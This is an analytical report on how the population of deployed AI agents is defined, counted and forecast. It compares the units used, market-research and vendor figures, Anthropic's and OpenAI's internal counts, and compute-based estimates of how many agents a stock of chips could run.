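# How the number of deployed AI agents could grow: models, assumptions and evidence

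## What counts as a population of AI agents and how it can grow

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited human direction. A customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. The population of AI agents is the number of them at work, so any forecast of it has to define what counts as one agent. The population can grow much faster than a human workforce, because anyone with a trained model and enough computer chips can start another copy in seconds. But each copy costs money to run, and customers pay only for work they want done, so a forecast also has to consider hardware, costs and demand together.

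Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on the market, uses four tests instead of choosing a definition. A system has to work mostly without human input, break a high-level goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. A chatbot that only answers questions fails the third test, so it does not count as an agent however many people use it.

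### From one model to many agents

Training a model produces a large file of numbers called weights. Running the trained model is called inference. During inference, chips load the weights, take in text and generate more text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Inference doesn't change the weights, so an operator can copy the file to as many chips as it can buy or rent.

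One running copy is an instance. Many instances can share a chip and a single set of weights in memory. A serving system handles many sessions in a batch, works out the next token for each, and keeps them apart by storing a separate context for every session, which includes the instructions, the tool results and the steps so far. Engineers call the stored form of that context the KV cache, and it saves the chip from reprocessing the whole history at every step. In hardware terms, agents on the same chip differ mostly in what each has stored in memory, and clearing that memory ends the session.

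The number of agents a chip can run at once depends on how fast each one has to run, because adding sessions raises the system's total output but slows each agent down. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions of up to 200 turns and adds more of them until the hardware misses a speed target of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. The hardware matters as much. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 concurrent agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. Some of that gap may come from tuning, since Nvidia configured the GB300 system and Artificial Analysis configured the H200.

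Sessions also come and go in ways that employees do not. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes on a talk by Clement Pang, who builds software for running large groups of agents. In Pang's system, a long-running agent can pass its knowledge to a new one and shut down, and an agent waiting for a software test can switch off until a small script wakes it. The choice of unit determines whether the first case counts as one agent or two, and whether the switched-off agent in the second case counts at all.

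### Five units

People use "the number of agents" to mean at least five different quantities. Suppose a parcel company with 300 employees uses agents to handle complaints, routing and invoices seven days a week.

| Unit | What it counts | Parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent products | Products the company has bought | 3 |
| Configured agents | Saved set-ups of instructions, tools and permissions | 120 |
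| Agents active in a day | Set-ups that did any work that day | 45 |
| Concurrent agents | Sessions running at the same moment | 10 on average, 60 at the peak |
| Full-time equivalents | Weekly running hours divided by 40 | 42 |

All five totals are correct. The 45 active agents together run for 240 hours a day, which is an average of 10 sessions at any moment. That makes 1,680 hours a week, or 42 working weeks of 40 hours. The peak of 60 sessions exceeds the 45 active agents because the complaints agent opens a new session for every complaint.

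Product counts show little beyond how varied the market is. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 products, and they generally listed a company's ready-made agent and its kit for building similar ones as a single product, even though customers might build thousands of agents with the kit. Nearly all 30 products ran on just three families of models.

The number of configured agents is the easiest to inflate, because saving a set-up takes almost no effort and the agent may never run. Bill McDermott, the head of the software company ServiceNow, predicted in ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* that the average Fortune 500 company would have 2.5 agents per employee within two years. If he meant configured agents, a company could reach that ratio in an afternoon, but if he meant sessions running day and night, the agents would run for about ten times as many hours as the existing staff work.

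That multiplier is 4.2 because a session that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, and a person's working week is 40 hours. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same conversion to equate 1.9 billion concurrent agents with the working hours of 8 billion people. The 1.9 billion figure is an estimate of what future hardware could run, and the conversion assumes that every session runs nonstop.

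Full-time equivalents measure hours, which are a poor guide to work done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday among the company's research staff. Jungco (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures only running time and doesn't mean each researcher has gained the equivalent of three more. The measure can even fall when agents get faster. If faster chips let the parcel company's agents clear the same complaints in half the time, its full-time equivalents would drop from 42 to 21 with no loss of service.

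### The accounting identity

For concurrent agents, a simple identity ties the count to the hardware:

> agents running = inference capacity × share given to agents × utilisation ÷ capacity needed per agent

Inference capacity is the amount of model output the installed hardware can produce in a given time. The share is the fraction of that capacity that serves agents rather than chatbots or image generators. Utilisation is the fraction of the agents' share in use at an average moment, and the last term is the capacity one session uses at the chosen speed. If capacity is measured in chips for simplicity, an operator that has 1,000 chips, gives 30% of them to agents, keeps half of those busy and needs 0.05 of a chip per agent runs 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 3,000 agents.

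Only rough values exist for the real terms. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and used around 44% of it for inference and the rest for training and experiments. Agents share the inference portion with chat. Outside the leading developers, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* names smaller language-model companies, recommender systems, robotics, and image and sound generation as likely users of AI chips. Anyone who divides the world's whole stock of AI chips by what one agent needs is assuming that agents use 100% of the stock.

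Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% utilisation for OpenAI's inference, meaning the fraction of a chip's theoretical arithmetic capacity that goes into useful output. This has little to do with whether the chip is idle at night. A benchmark such as Artificial Analysis's counts agents running on real hardware, so its result already includes the loss from unused arithmetic capacity. Multiplying that result by 5% to 30% would count the same loss twice.

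Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors. Suppose that over a year the operator doubles its chips, raises the agents' share from 30% to 45%, keeps utilisation constant and installs software that halves the capacity each agent needs. The number of agents rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 2 = 6, from 3,000 to 18,000. Adding the percentage gains (100, 50 and 100) would give only 10,500. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a real example from November 2026, in which capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power yielded about 1.8 times as much agent work. Multiplying the 4.6 by the efficiency gain would count that gain twice.

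The factors also differ in how long they can contribute to growth. Agents' share can rise from 45% to at most 100%, a little over twofold, and utilisation can at most double from 50%. Sustained growth has to come from more hardware or from agents that need less of it.

### The feedback loop

The revenue agents earn this year helps determine how many can run next year. Customers pay an operator for the work its agents do. The operator covers its running costs and spends part of what remains, the reinvestment share, on capacity to run more agents. Larger production lowers the cost of each agent-hour, partly because chipmakers and operators learn as they produce more (the experience curve) and partly because a bigger operation is cheaper per unit at any one time (economies of scale). Cheaper agents become worth using for jobs that did not justify the price before, so sales grow and the operator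 has more to spend. Better models also make agents worth using for more jobs. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* gives the example of a business that can now fix a process that used to take up too much specialist time. Companies and their investors, not the agents, own the assets and make the decisions in this loop.

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. She concluded that more capacity would have brought faster adoption and more revenue.

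Friar's figures fit the loop, but they would look much the same if investors had paid for the chips and customers had come later. The revenue also includes ordinary chat subscriptions, so it does not measure what agents earn. The loop is also slow because, as Friar says, a company has to commit to computing capacity years in advance.

### Where the loop can break

Demand for agents may run out before computing power does. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power they project served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If recent trends continue, the leading developers' revenue will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either buyers will want far more agent work than the trend implies, prices will fall, or many agents will go unused.

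Months earlier, a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* raised the opposite concern, finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The two findings are compatible because the newsletter describes hardware already running, while Li and Bye look ahead to chips produced through 2027. Chip production is itself limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, and Li and Bye base their whole projection on shipments of it. Finished chips then need buildings and electricity. Artificial Analysis made agents per megawatt its main measure because power increasingly limits how much AI capacity anyone can install.

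Unreliable agents weaken the loop at the point where customers pay. OpenAI found that over half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Some failures are also hard to spot. Clark (2026) notes in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* that agents tend to go wrong silently, where other software would crash or show an error.

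So someone has to check the agents' work, and people are harder to add than sessions. Brian Elliott, a former technology executive whom Clark interviewed, can run no more than two or three agents at once. If each of the parcel company's 300 employees had the same limit, they could supervise at most 900 sessions, however cheap chips became. Some people can run more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1% of the company's own daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day, or seven or eight agents at a time if those hours all fell within a working day. Still, even at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Once people are supervising as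 many agents as they can, further growth requires agents that they trust with less checking.

Government or company policy can stop agents directly, but its effect on the total number is less clear. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%, but an increase in chips used for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Those chips were used for research rather than for agents for sale, but a rule against one kind of agent for sale may also mostly free up chips for another.

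### Why the number matters

The case for very fast economic growth from AI depends on the size of this population. As Epoch AI summarises it, a shortage of labour holds back growth, and nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double the number of AI chips. The argument requires a great many agents that fully substitute for people. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could then do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate counted tokens rather than hours, so its unit differs from all five above. The world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, and Epoch AI judged that even perfect substitutes in that number would not bring explosive growth. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, considers 100 million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker,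 and likens the effect to doubling the US workforce, though the increase is nearer three-quarters of the 135 million full-time workers it cites. The productivity condition is the hard one to meet, and counting running hours cannot show whether AIs meet it.

The effect of AI agents on wages depends on both their number and their price. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 can do the same job for $1 to $10. With a gap that wide, employers will switch wherever an agent can do the task, so the amount of work that moves depends on how many agents are available. If capacity is short, buyers will bid up the price of agent time, which gives human pay more protection.

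A population of agents too small to move the world economy could still be large for one occupation. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000 people, so a small fraction of 7 million digital workers would outnumber them. If those agents could do AI research, they might improve the models and make inference more efficient, which would allow the same chips to run more agents. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but it recommends preparing for one now. OpenAI's own research uses more agent-hours than human hours, but the company does not expect overall progress to keep up with the growth in usage. Researchers spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that agents do worst, and experiments also need chips.

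## Counting the agents in use today

Nobody counts the world's agents directly. Market-research firms estimate the total with models, software companies publish averages for their own customers, and a few AI developers have reported how many agents run on their own systems. The developers' figures are the easiest to trust but cover only a small fraction of the total, so any worldwide figure still depends on a model.

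### IDC's world total

Several of the totals in circulation come from the market-research firm IDC. According to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, IDC estimates that 28.6 million agents were active on a given day in 2025 and projects 79.4 million for 2026 and 2.216 billion for 2030. These figures imply growth by a factor of about 2.8 from 2025 to 2026 (79.4 ÷ 28.6), then by about 2.3 a year through 2030 (the fourth root of a roughly 28-fold rise over four years).

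IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), published seven months earlier, projected more than 1 billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. The July series, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, reaches about 960 million in 2029. The "40 times" also implies about 25 million agents in 2025, close to the 28.6 million in the series. Both forecasts probably come from the same model, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation. Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025), a company blog post, cites an older and much higher IDC projection of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, when the July series would have only about 420 million.

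IDC's model covers agents built into other software, standalone agents, agents that customers set up with little code, and agents that companies build from scratch. Perilli (2026), in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a slide deck for IDC, expects standalone agents and those that customers set up themselves to dominate by 2030. IDC counts daily active agents, which corresponds to the parcel company's 45 set-ups that did any work that day. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed daily active agents as a better guide to useful work than model size or token use. But an agent that files one expense claim seems to count the same as one that runs all night.

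IDC's other projections for 2029 suggest that the average agent in the model does little. The firm expects the agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day at a computing cost of $68 billion a year. With a billion agents, each would carry out 217 actions a day at a cost of about 19 cents. IDC also projects 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, or 17 per action. Seventeen tokens is about a dozen words, barely enough for a single instruction to a tool, so the token figure is either too low or mixes two units.

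IDC sells research to technology companies, and in its December article it told them that "the time to act is now". Baidu also has a commercial interest, because it builds agents. These interests don't make the series wrong, but even the 2025 value is best read as an estimate from a model.

### Agents per company

Gartner (2026), another research firm, predicts that an average global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is at least 10,000-fold growth in three years, or more than 21-fold a year. Gartner doesn't define an agent or explain its method in the press release.

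Gartner's 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with IDC's. If 500 companies each had fewer than 15 agents, they would have fewer than 7,500 in total, or less than 0.03% of IDC's 28.6 million. The world's biggest companies surely had a larger share, so the two firms must be counting different things. Gartner may have counted only agents that IT departments set up deliberately, while IDC includes agents that come with software a company already uses.

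Gartner's two figures may also be based on different definitions. Much of its press release concerns agents that employees create and share, some without permission. The 2028 forecast of 150,000 agents is roughly one for every employee at companies of that size. If the forecast includes employee-made agents, that is believable as a count of saved set-ups, but we could infer very little from it about how many would be running.

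Companies' own IT staff expect far fewer agents. Computer Weekly's *Governance lags agentic AI adoption in the UK, says Salesforce* describes a survey of 1,050 IT professionals in nine markets by MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, in October and November 2025. Their organisations had an average of 12 agents, projected to rise 67% to about 20 over two years. The gap between 20 agents in late 2027 and 150,000 in 2028 is too wide for a difference in optimism to explain.

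Respondents may also not know how many agents their companies have. Gartner advises companies to build a central inventory using software that finds unregistered agents, and a company that needs such software can't give a reliable total in a survey. Gartner sells advice on this problem, and the press release directs clients to its paid reports. Gartner also doesn't treat the number of agents as a measure of output. Gartner (2026) separately forecasts that agents will outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople will say agents have made them more productive.

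Salesforce has better evidence because it can see what customers do on its own agent platform, Agentforce. Okoone's company blog post *AI agent workforces are growing fast, while deployment time is falling* reports from Salesforce's index that customers had an average of five agents in production in February 2025 and 13 in April 2026. The average therefore grew about 7% a month, or 2.25-fold a year.

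Salesforce (2026) included only businesses that had agents in production in every month of the period. This excludes a customer that tried agents and gave up, as well as one that started in June 2025 and still has only two. Both exclusions probably raise the average. The index can't show how many businesses kept using agents, so it doesn't support the claim by Enterprise DNA, another company blog, that it is a "definitive answer" on whether businesses deploy agents at scale. For the same reason, multiplying the average of 13 agents by the number of companies in an economy would be a serious mistake.

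In the same index, Salesforce also reports much faster growth rates for two other measures. "Agentic work units", each a single task, decision or action by an agent, were growing by 15% a month, and actions per customer account grew by 31% a month. Over the 14 months in which the number of agents per customer rose 2.6-fold, work units would grow about sevenfold at that rate, and actions per account more than fortyfold. A forecaster using only this index could choose any of these three measures to represent "agent growth".

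Agents still passed 32% of customer-service cases to a person, and Forkast takes the steady rate as a sign that they are handling more cases without becoming more autonomous. CX Dive reports critics' complaint that work units can fail to reflect business results such as higher revenue or lower costs. Salesforce has a financial interest in these numbers, since Agentforce brings in about $1.2 billion a year, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*.

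### Agents observed running

The best direct count comes from Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. If that was the average around the clock, the agents ran for as many hours each week as 126,000 people working 40 hours.

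Anthropic is well placed to count these agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checks every action they take before it takes effect, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents ran nonstop and made a billion decisions that month, each made one about every 80 seconds. Sessions that people had opened and forgotten would not act that often, although the billion may include decisions made on other platforms.

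The figure is still self-reported, and it covers only one platform at one AI developer. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like these. Until it does, nobody outside the company can check how it counts agents that are waiting for a reply or that were started by another agent.

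A comparison with OpenAI suggests that such details matter. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday equals 24.8 agent-hours. With five workdays a week, that averages about three-quarters of an agent running at any moment of the full seven-day week for each member of its research staff. At that rate, keeping 30,000 agents running would take about 40,000 researchers. Epoch AI put the combined staff of all the leading developers at around 10,000, and hiring since then is unlikely to explain the difference. Either Anthropic's staff use agents far more heavily than OpenAI's researchers do, or the two companies count differently.

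Anthropic's numbers can also be used to roughly convert IDC's count of daily active agents into a number running at once. An Anthropic agent makes a little over 1,000 decisions a day, against 217 actions for the average agent in IDC's model. If a decision and an action take about the same time, IDC's agents run for a fifth of the day, and 79.4 million daily active agents would mean 16 million running at once. IDC's token figure gives a much lower estimate. At 60 tokens a second, one of the speeds in Artificial Analysis' hardware test, an agent would get through its 3,700 tokens a day in about a minute, and only 57,000 agents would be running at once. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 280, and both apply projections for 2029 to 2026. The 16 million is more believable, because the token figure implies a very implausible 17 tokens per action, but it still deserves little weight.

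For agents that customers use, a developer could settle the question by publishing how many sessions start and how long they last:

> concurrent agents = sessions started per hour × average session length in hours

A coding agent with 50,000 new sessions an hour, each lasting six minutes, has 50,000 × 0.1 hours = 5,000 sessions running at once. If sessions lengthen to 12 minutes, it has 10,000, even with no new users. Something like this may be happening with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 in three months. Those are extreme cases, and the average length, which the calculation needs, may have grown much less. A count of weekly users is easier to publish, but it can't replace either the number of new sessions per hour or their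 average length.

Developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about how they perform in the world. The 2025 AI Agent Index records each product's origins, design, capabilities and safety features, and Staufer and colleagues found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Even a complete entry would not let a reader work out how many copies of the product are running.

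### How many firms use agents

Surveys of firms measure whether a business uses agents at all, which is easier than counting the agents. IDC reported in December 2025 that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had put agents into production. Use also varies within firms. Perilli presents an IDC survey of 992 enterprises in which 60% were investing in agents for IT and only 13% for legal work.

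These shares are useful mainly as a check on the averages per company. If 1,000 large firms resembled IDC's American sample, 400 of them would have agents in production. If those 400 had 13 agents each, like Salesforce's long-standing customers, the total would be 5,200. Applying the 13 to all 1,000 firms would give 13,000, two and a half times as many.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In the MuleSoft survey, 89% of British and Irish organisations said they already deployed AI agents. Computer Weekly notes that in the report's foreword, Beena Ammanath of Deloitte puts the share of organisations that have deployed "autonomous agents" at 40%. Geography may explain part of the gap, but the word "autonomous" probably explains some of it too, since more companies would call a chatbot that looks up orders an agent than would call it autonomous.

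A change of wording partway through a series is worse, because it can look like growth. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and it then broadened the question to any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so results from before and after the change are better plotted as separate lines. The question also covers every kind of AI, so the result is at best an upper limit on the share of businesses using agents.

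### Idle agents and split tasks

A count of configured agents, like the parcel company's 120, includes idle ones. Salesforce's 13 agents per customer are in production, but the figure has a similar weakness because an agent that answers four questions a week counts as much as one that works through every night. Counts of running sessions have a milder version of the problem, since they may include agents waiting for a person to approve their next step.

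Agents can also share one job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety research project in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours. This work could be counted as nine agents, one project or 20 working weeks of 40 hours. If Anthropic had divided the same 800 hours among 90 agents, the number of agents would have been ten times higher, but the computing time would have been the same. So the number of agents can grow partly because people split tasks among more of them.

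Some commercial systems already divide one piece of work among several agents. Siemens receives about 2,800 unqualified sales leads a week, and Salesforce describes how one agent contacts each potential customer while another gathers missing information and passes the lead to the right division. Those 2,800 leads therefore involve two configured agents and up to 5,600 sessions a week. Some coding sessions consist mostly of managing other agents, which Anthropic treats as a separate category when it classifies Claude Code use. Adding those sessions to the ones they start gives a total that is suitable for estimating how much hardware the agents need, but not how many jobs they are doing.

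The table gives the main figures with their units, which nobody should add together or join into a single trend.

| Measure | Date | Value | Unit | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMTPost, citing IDC | 2025 | 28.6 million | Agents active in a day, worldwide | Low: probably a model's estimate |
| TMTPost, citing IDC | 2026 | 79.4 million | Same | Low: projection |
| TMTPost, citing IDC | 2030 | 2.216 billion | Same | Very low: long-range projection |
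| IDC | 2029 | Over 1 billion | Active agents, worldwide | Very low: probably the same model |
| Gartner | 2025 | Fewer than 15 | Agents in use per global Fortune 500 company | Low: no definition or method |
| Gartner | 2028 | Over 150,000 | Same wording, perhaps a broader meaning | Very low: no definition or method |
| MuleSoft survey, from Computer Weekly | Late 2025 | 12 | Agents per organisation | Low to moderate: relies on what IT staff know |
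| Salesforce index, from Okoone | April 2026 | 13 | Agents in production per customer | Good for customers that kept using agents, poor for other firms |
| Anthropic's count, from CNA | August 2026 | About 30,000 | Concurrent agents on one internal platform | Fairly good for that platform, but self-reported |
| IDC | December 2025 | 40% in the US, 27% in China | Enterprises with agents in production | Moderate: depends on the wording |

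## Estimating how many agents a stock of chips can run

Chips are easier to count than agents, so several researchers have estimated the number of agents by dividing the capacity of a stock of chips by what one agent needs. The result is an upper limit on how many agents could run, whether or not there is work for them, so it isn't comparable with a count of agents in use, such as Anthropic's 30,000. The four methods below differ mainly in how they decide what one agent needs, and their estimates for the same chips differ by a factor of more than 200.

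### Reusing the training chips

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the developer still has the chips when training ends. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the same organisation, did the calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. He estimated that the model had roughly 500 billion parameters, or weights. A model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so each token would take 10¹² operations and the training chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. He allowed 10 tokens a second for each copy, a generous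 estimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at once.

For later models, he assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before. Training would then take 100 times the computing power, but generating each token would take only ten times as much, so the number of copies would rise tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

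A little algebra shows what drives this result. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, against two for each token generated, so the number of parameters cancels out:

> copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

With 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate for GPT-4 is 3 × 10¹³ ÷ (9.9 million × 10), or about 300,000 agents. The size of the model does not affect the result. Davidson's tenfold growth per generation comes entirely from assuming that developers use ten times as much data and finish training in the same time.

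The other assumption, about size, has not held up. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4. He expected a copy of GPT-5 to need ten times as much compute to run as GPT-4, but on that estimate it would need less than he assumed for GPT-4.

Two forecasts from 2024 use versions of the same argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *Situational Awareness* that better software would keep the cost of running the best models roughly flat, and expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

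Much of the disagreement comes from how much output counts as one person's. Aschenbrenner set human thought at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. Davidson's chips would run 1.8 million copies of GPT-4 at 100 tokens a minute, or 2.6 million at an average typing speed of 52 words a minute. The size of the training run matters even more. Davidson once considered an AI that took 10³⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. The computing power needed to train it in a year could run about 3 trillion copies.

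Inferring how many chips a company has from the size of a training run made sense when outsiders could estimate the run but knew little about the company's chips. There is less reason to do this now that analysts estimate the chips directly. A large developer also has far more hardware than one training run uses, and it soon starts training its next model.

### Dividing by the brain's computation

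Another approach is to assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, regardless of how much existing models use. The usual figure comes from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy by Joe Carlsmith, who thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks. He added that the right software might be very hard to create.

Epoch AI applied this figure to OpenAI's hardware in 2025. OpenAI's inference chips carried out about 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second. Dividing by 10¹⁵ operations a second per worker gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

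The result depends on the assumption that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and nobody has established the true figure. The estimate also isn't based on any existing model, and the compute GPT-5 needs for a task doesn't depend on how much the brain would need.

### Counting tokens

Epoch AI's main estimate for OpenAI, the 7 million "digital workers" mentioned earlier, starts with the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce. Epoch AI worked out that number in two ways.

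OpenAI's daily token output can be estimated from its hardware or from its usage. For the hardware estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference. If together they performed 10²⁵ operations a day, and each token took between 100 billion and 600 billion operations, they could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for developers' use of the models through OpenAI's programming interface brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

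The 7 million total combines a hardware-based estimate of what the chips could produce with a message-based estimate of what customers received, mostly in ordinary chat. It is therefore neither a strict upper limit nor a count of agents at work. The two estimates agree only roughly, at the low end of the hardware range.

The next step is to decide how many tokens a worker uses in a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.

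That assumes a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token's worth of human thought, which is doubtful. Epoch AI therefore tried a second conversion, using software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long the tasks AI can complete would take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

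Combining the two conversions gave the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from around 400,000 to around 300 million, a 750-fold range. Epoch AI used both because neither suits every job. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would "think" while doing the same work.

These figures also explain why the brain method gives such a small number on the same chips. At 10²⁵ operations and 19 trillion tokens a day, each token costs about 530 billion operations. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through 8.4 tokens a second, so GPT-5 can match that pace with about 4.4 trillion operations a second, roughly 225 times fewer than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The brain method also counts workers who never stop, while the token method counts eight-hour days, which adds another factor of three. Together the two factors account for almost the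 whole gap between 116,000 and 80 million. (Epoch AI says the brain method's answer is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.)

*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, reaches a similar estimate from prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did the work of 13 human hours. That is roughly $6 per human hour, which buys half an hour on a rented H100. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips could do 960,000 hours of human work every hour, equal to 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for METR tasks. Both estimates depend on METR's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Prices also include a profit margin, so the post probably overstates the chip time each task needs.

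The same post underestimates the share of knowledge workers that AI chips could replace, because it counts each worker as supplying an hour of work every hour, day and night. It estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2024 could supply 8 million hours of work every hour, compares this with 1 billion knowledge workers, and concludes that the chips could replace about 1% of them. But a billion people on 40-hour weeks supply only about 238 million hours of work in an average hour, so the share is over 3%.

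Agents create a further problem for token counts, because they have already read most of the tokens they process. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that more than 85% were cached prompts. At 240,000 tokens per day of human thought, 7.3 trillion tokens would equal 30 million days. Excluding cached tokens would reduce that to at most 4.6 million days, and some of the remaining tokens are still text that agents read rather than wrote.

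Cached tokens require little arithmetic, but the chip has to hold them in memory. A method that counts only operations therefore leaves out memory, which may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI later addressed part of this problem when it estimated the world's token output, by modelling two phases of inference separately. In prefill, the chip reads many tokens of new input at once, and arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, and with a long context it spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

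### Measuring agents on real chips

The most direct method is to load a chip with agents until it can't keep up. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test does this with recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software projects. Each request in these sessions contains 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, averaging about 27,000. Most of this input is tool results and earlier steps.

Each speed target is paired with a limit on the wait for the first token. At the slowest level, three-quarters of requests must receive at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must get their first token within 10 seconds. The limit on the wait drops to 5 seconds at 60 tokens a second and to 3 seconds at 180. Without such targets, an operator could claim to run almost any number of agents by running them all very slowly.

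Artificial Analysis lets hardware companies use the same shortcuts as commercial services. A system can reuse its KV cache, use a fast method to guess several tokens that the main model then checks together, and use different chips for reading the prompt and generating the output. A separate accuracy check stops companies from gaining capacity by making the model less accurate.

The test covers little beyond running the model. Nvidia explains that it replaces tool calls with pauses of realistic length, so no tools run. An operator would also need ordinary processors to run them. An agent still counts as concurrent during a pause, which suits the unit of measurement. Because the agents replay old sessions, the test does not measure whether they would finish a new job.

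Wccftech reports that GB300 chips can run 61,400 agents per megawatt, against 2,600 for the H200. This 24-fold difference is smaller than the 41-fold difference per chip because the GB300 draws more power, about 940 watts against 540, based on dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt. These figures include only the power used by the processors and their memory. If those took 60% of a data centre's electricity, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment, a one-megawatt site using GB300s would run about 37,000 agents.

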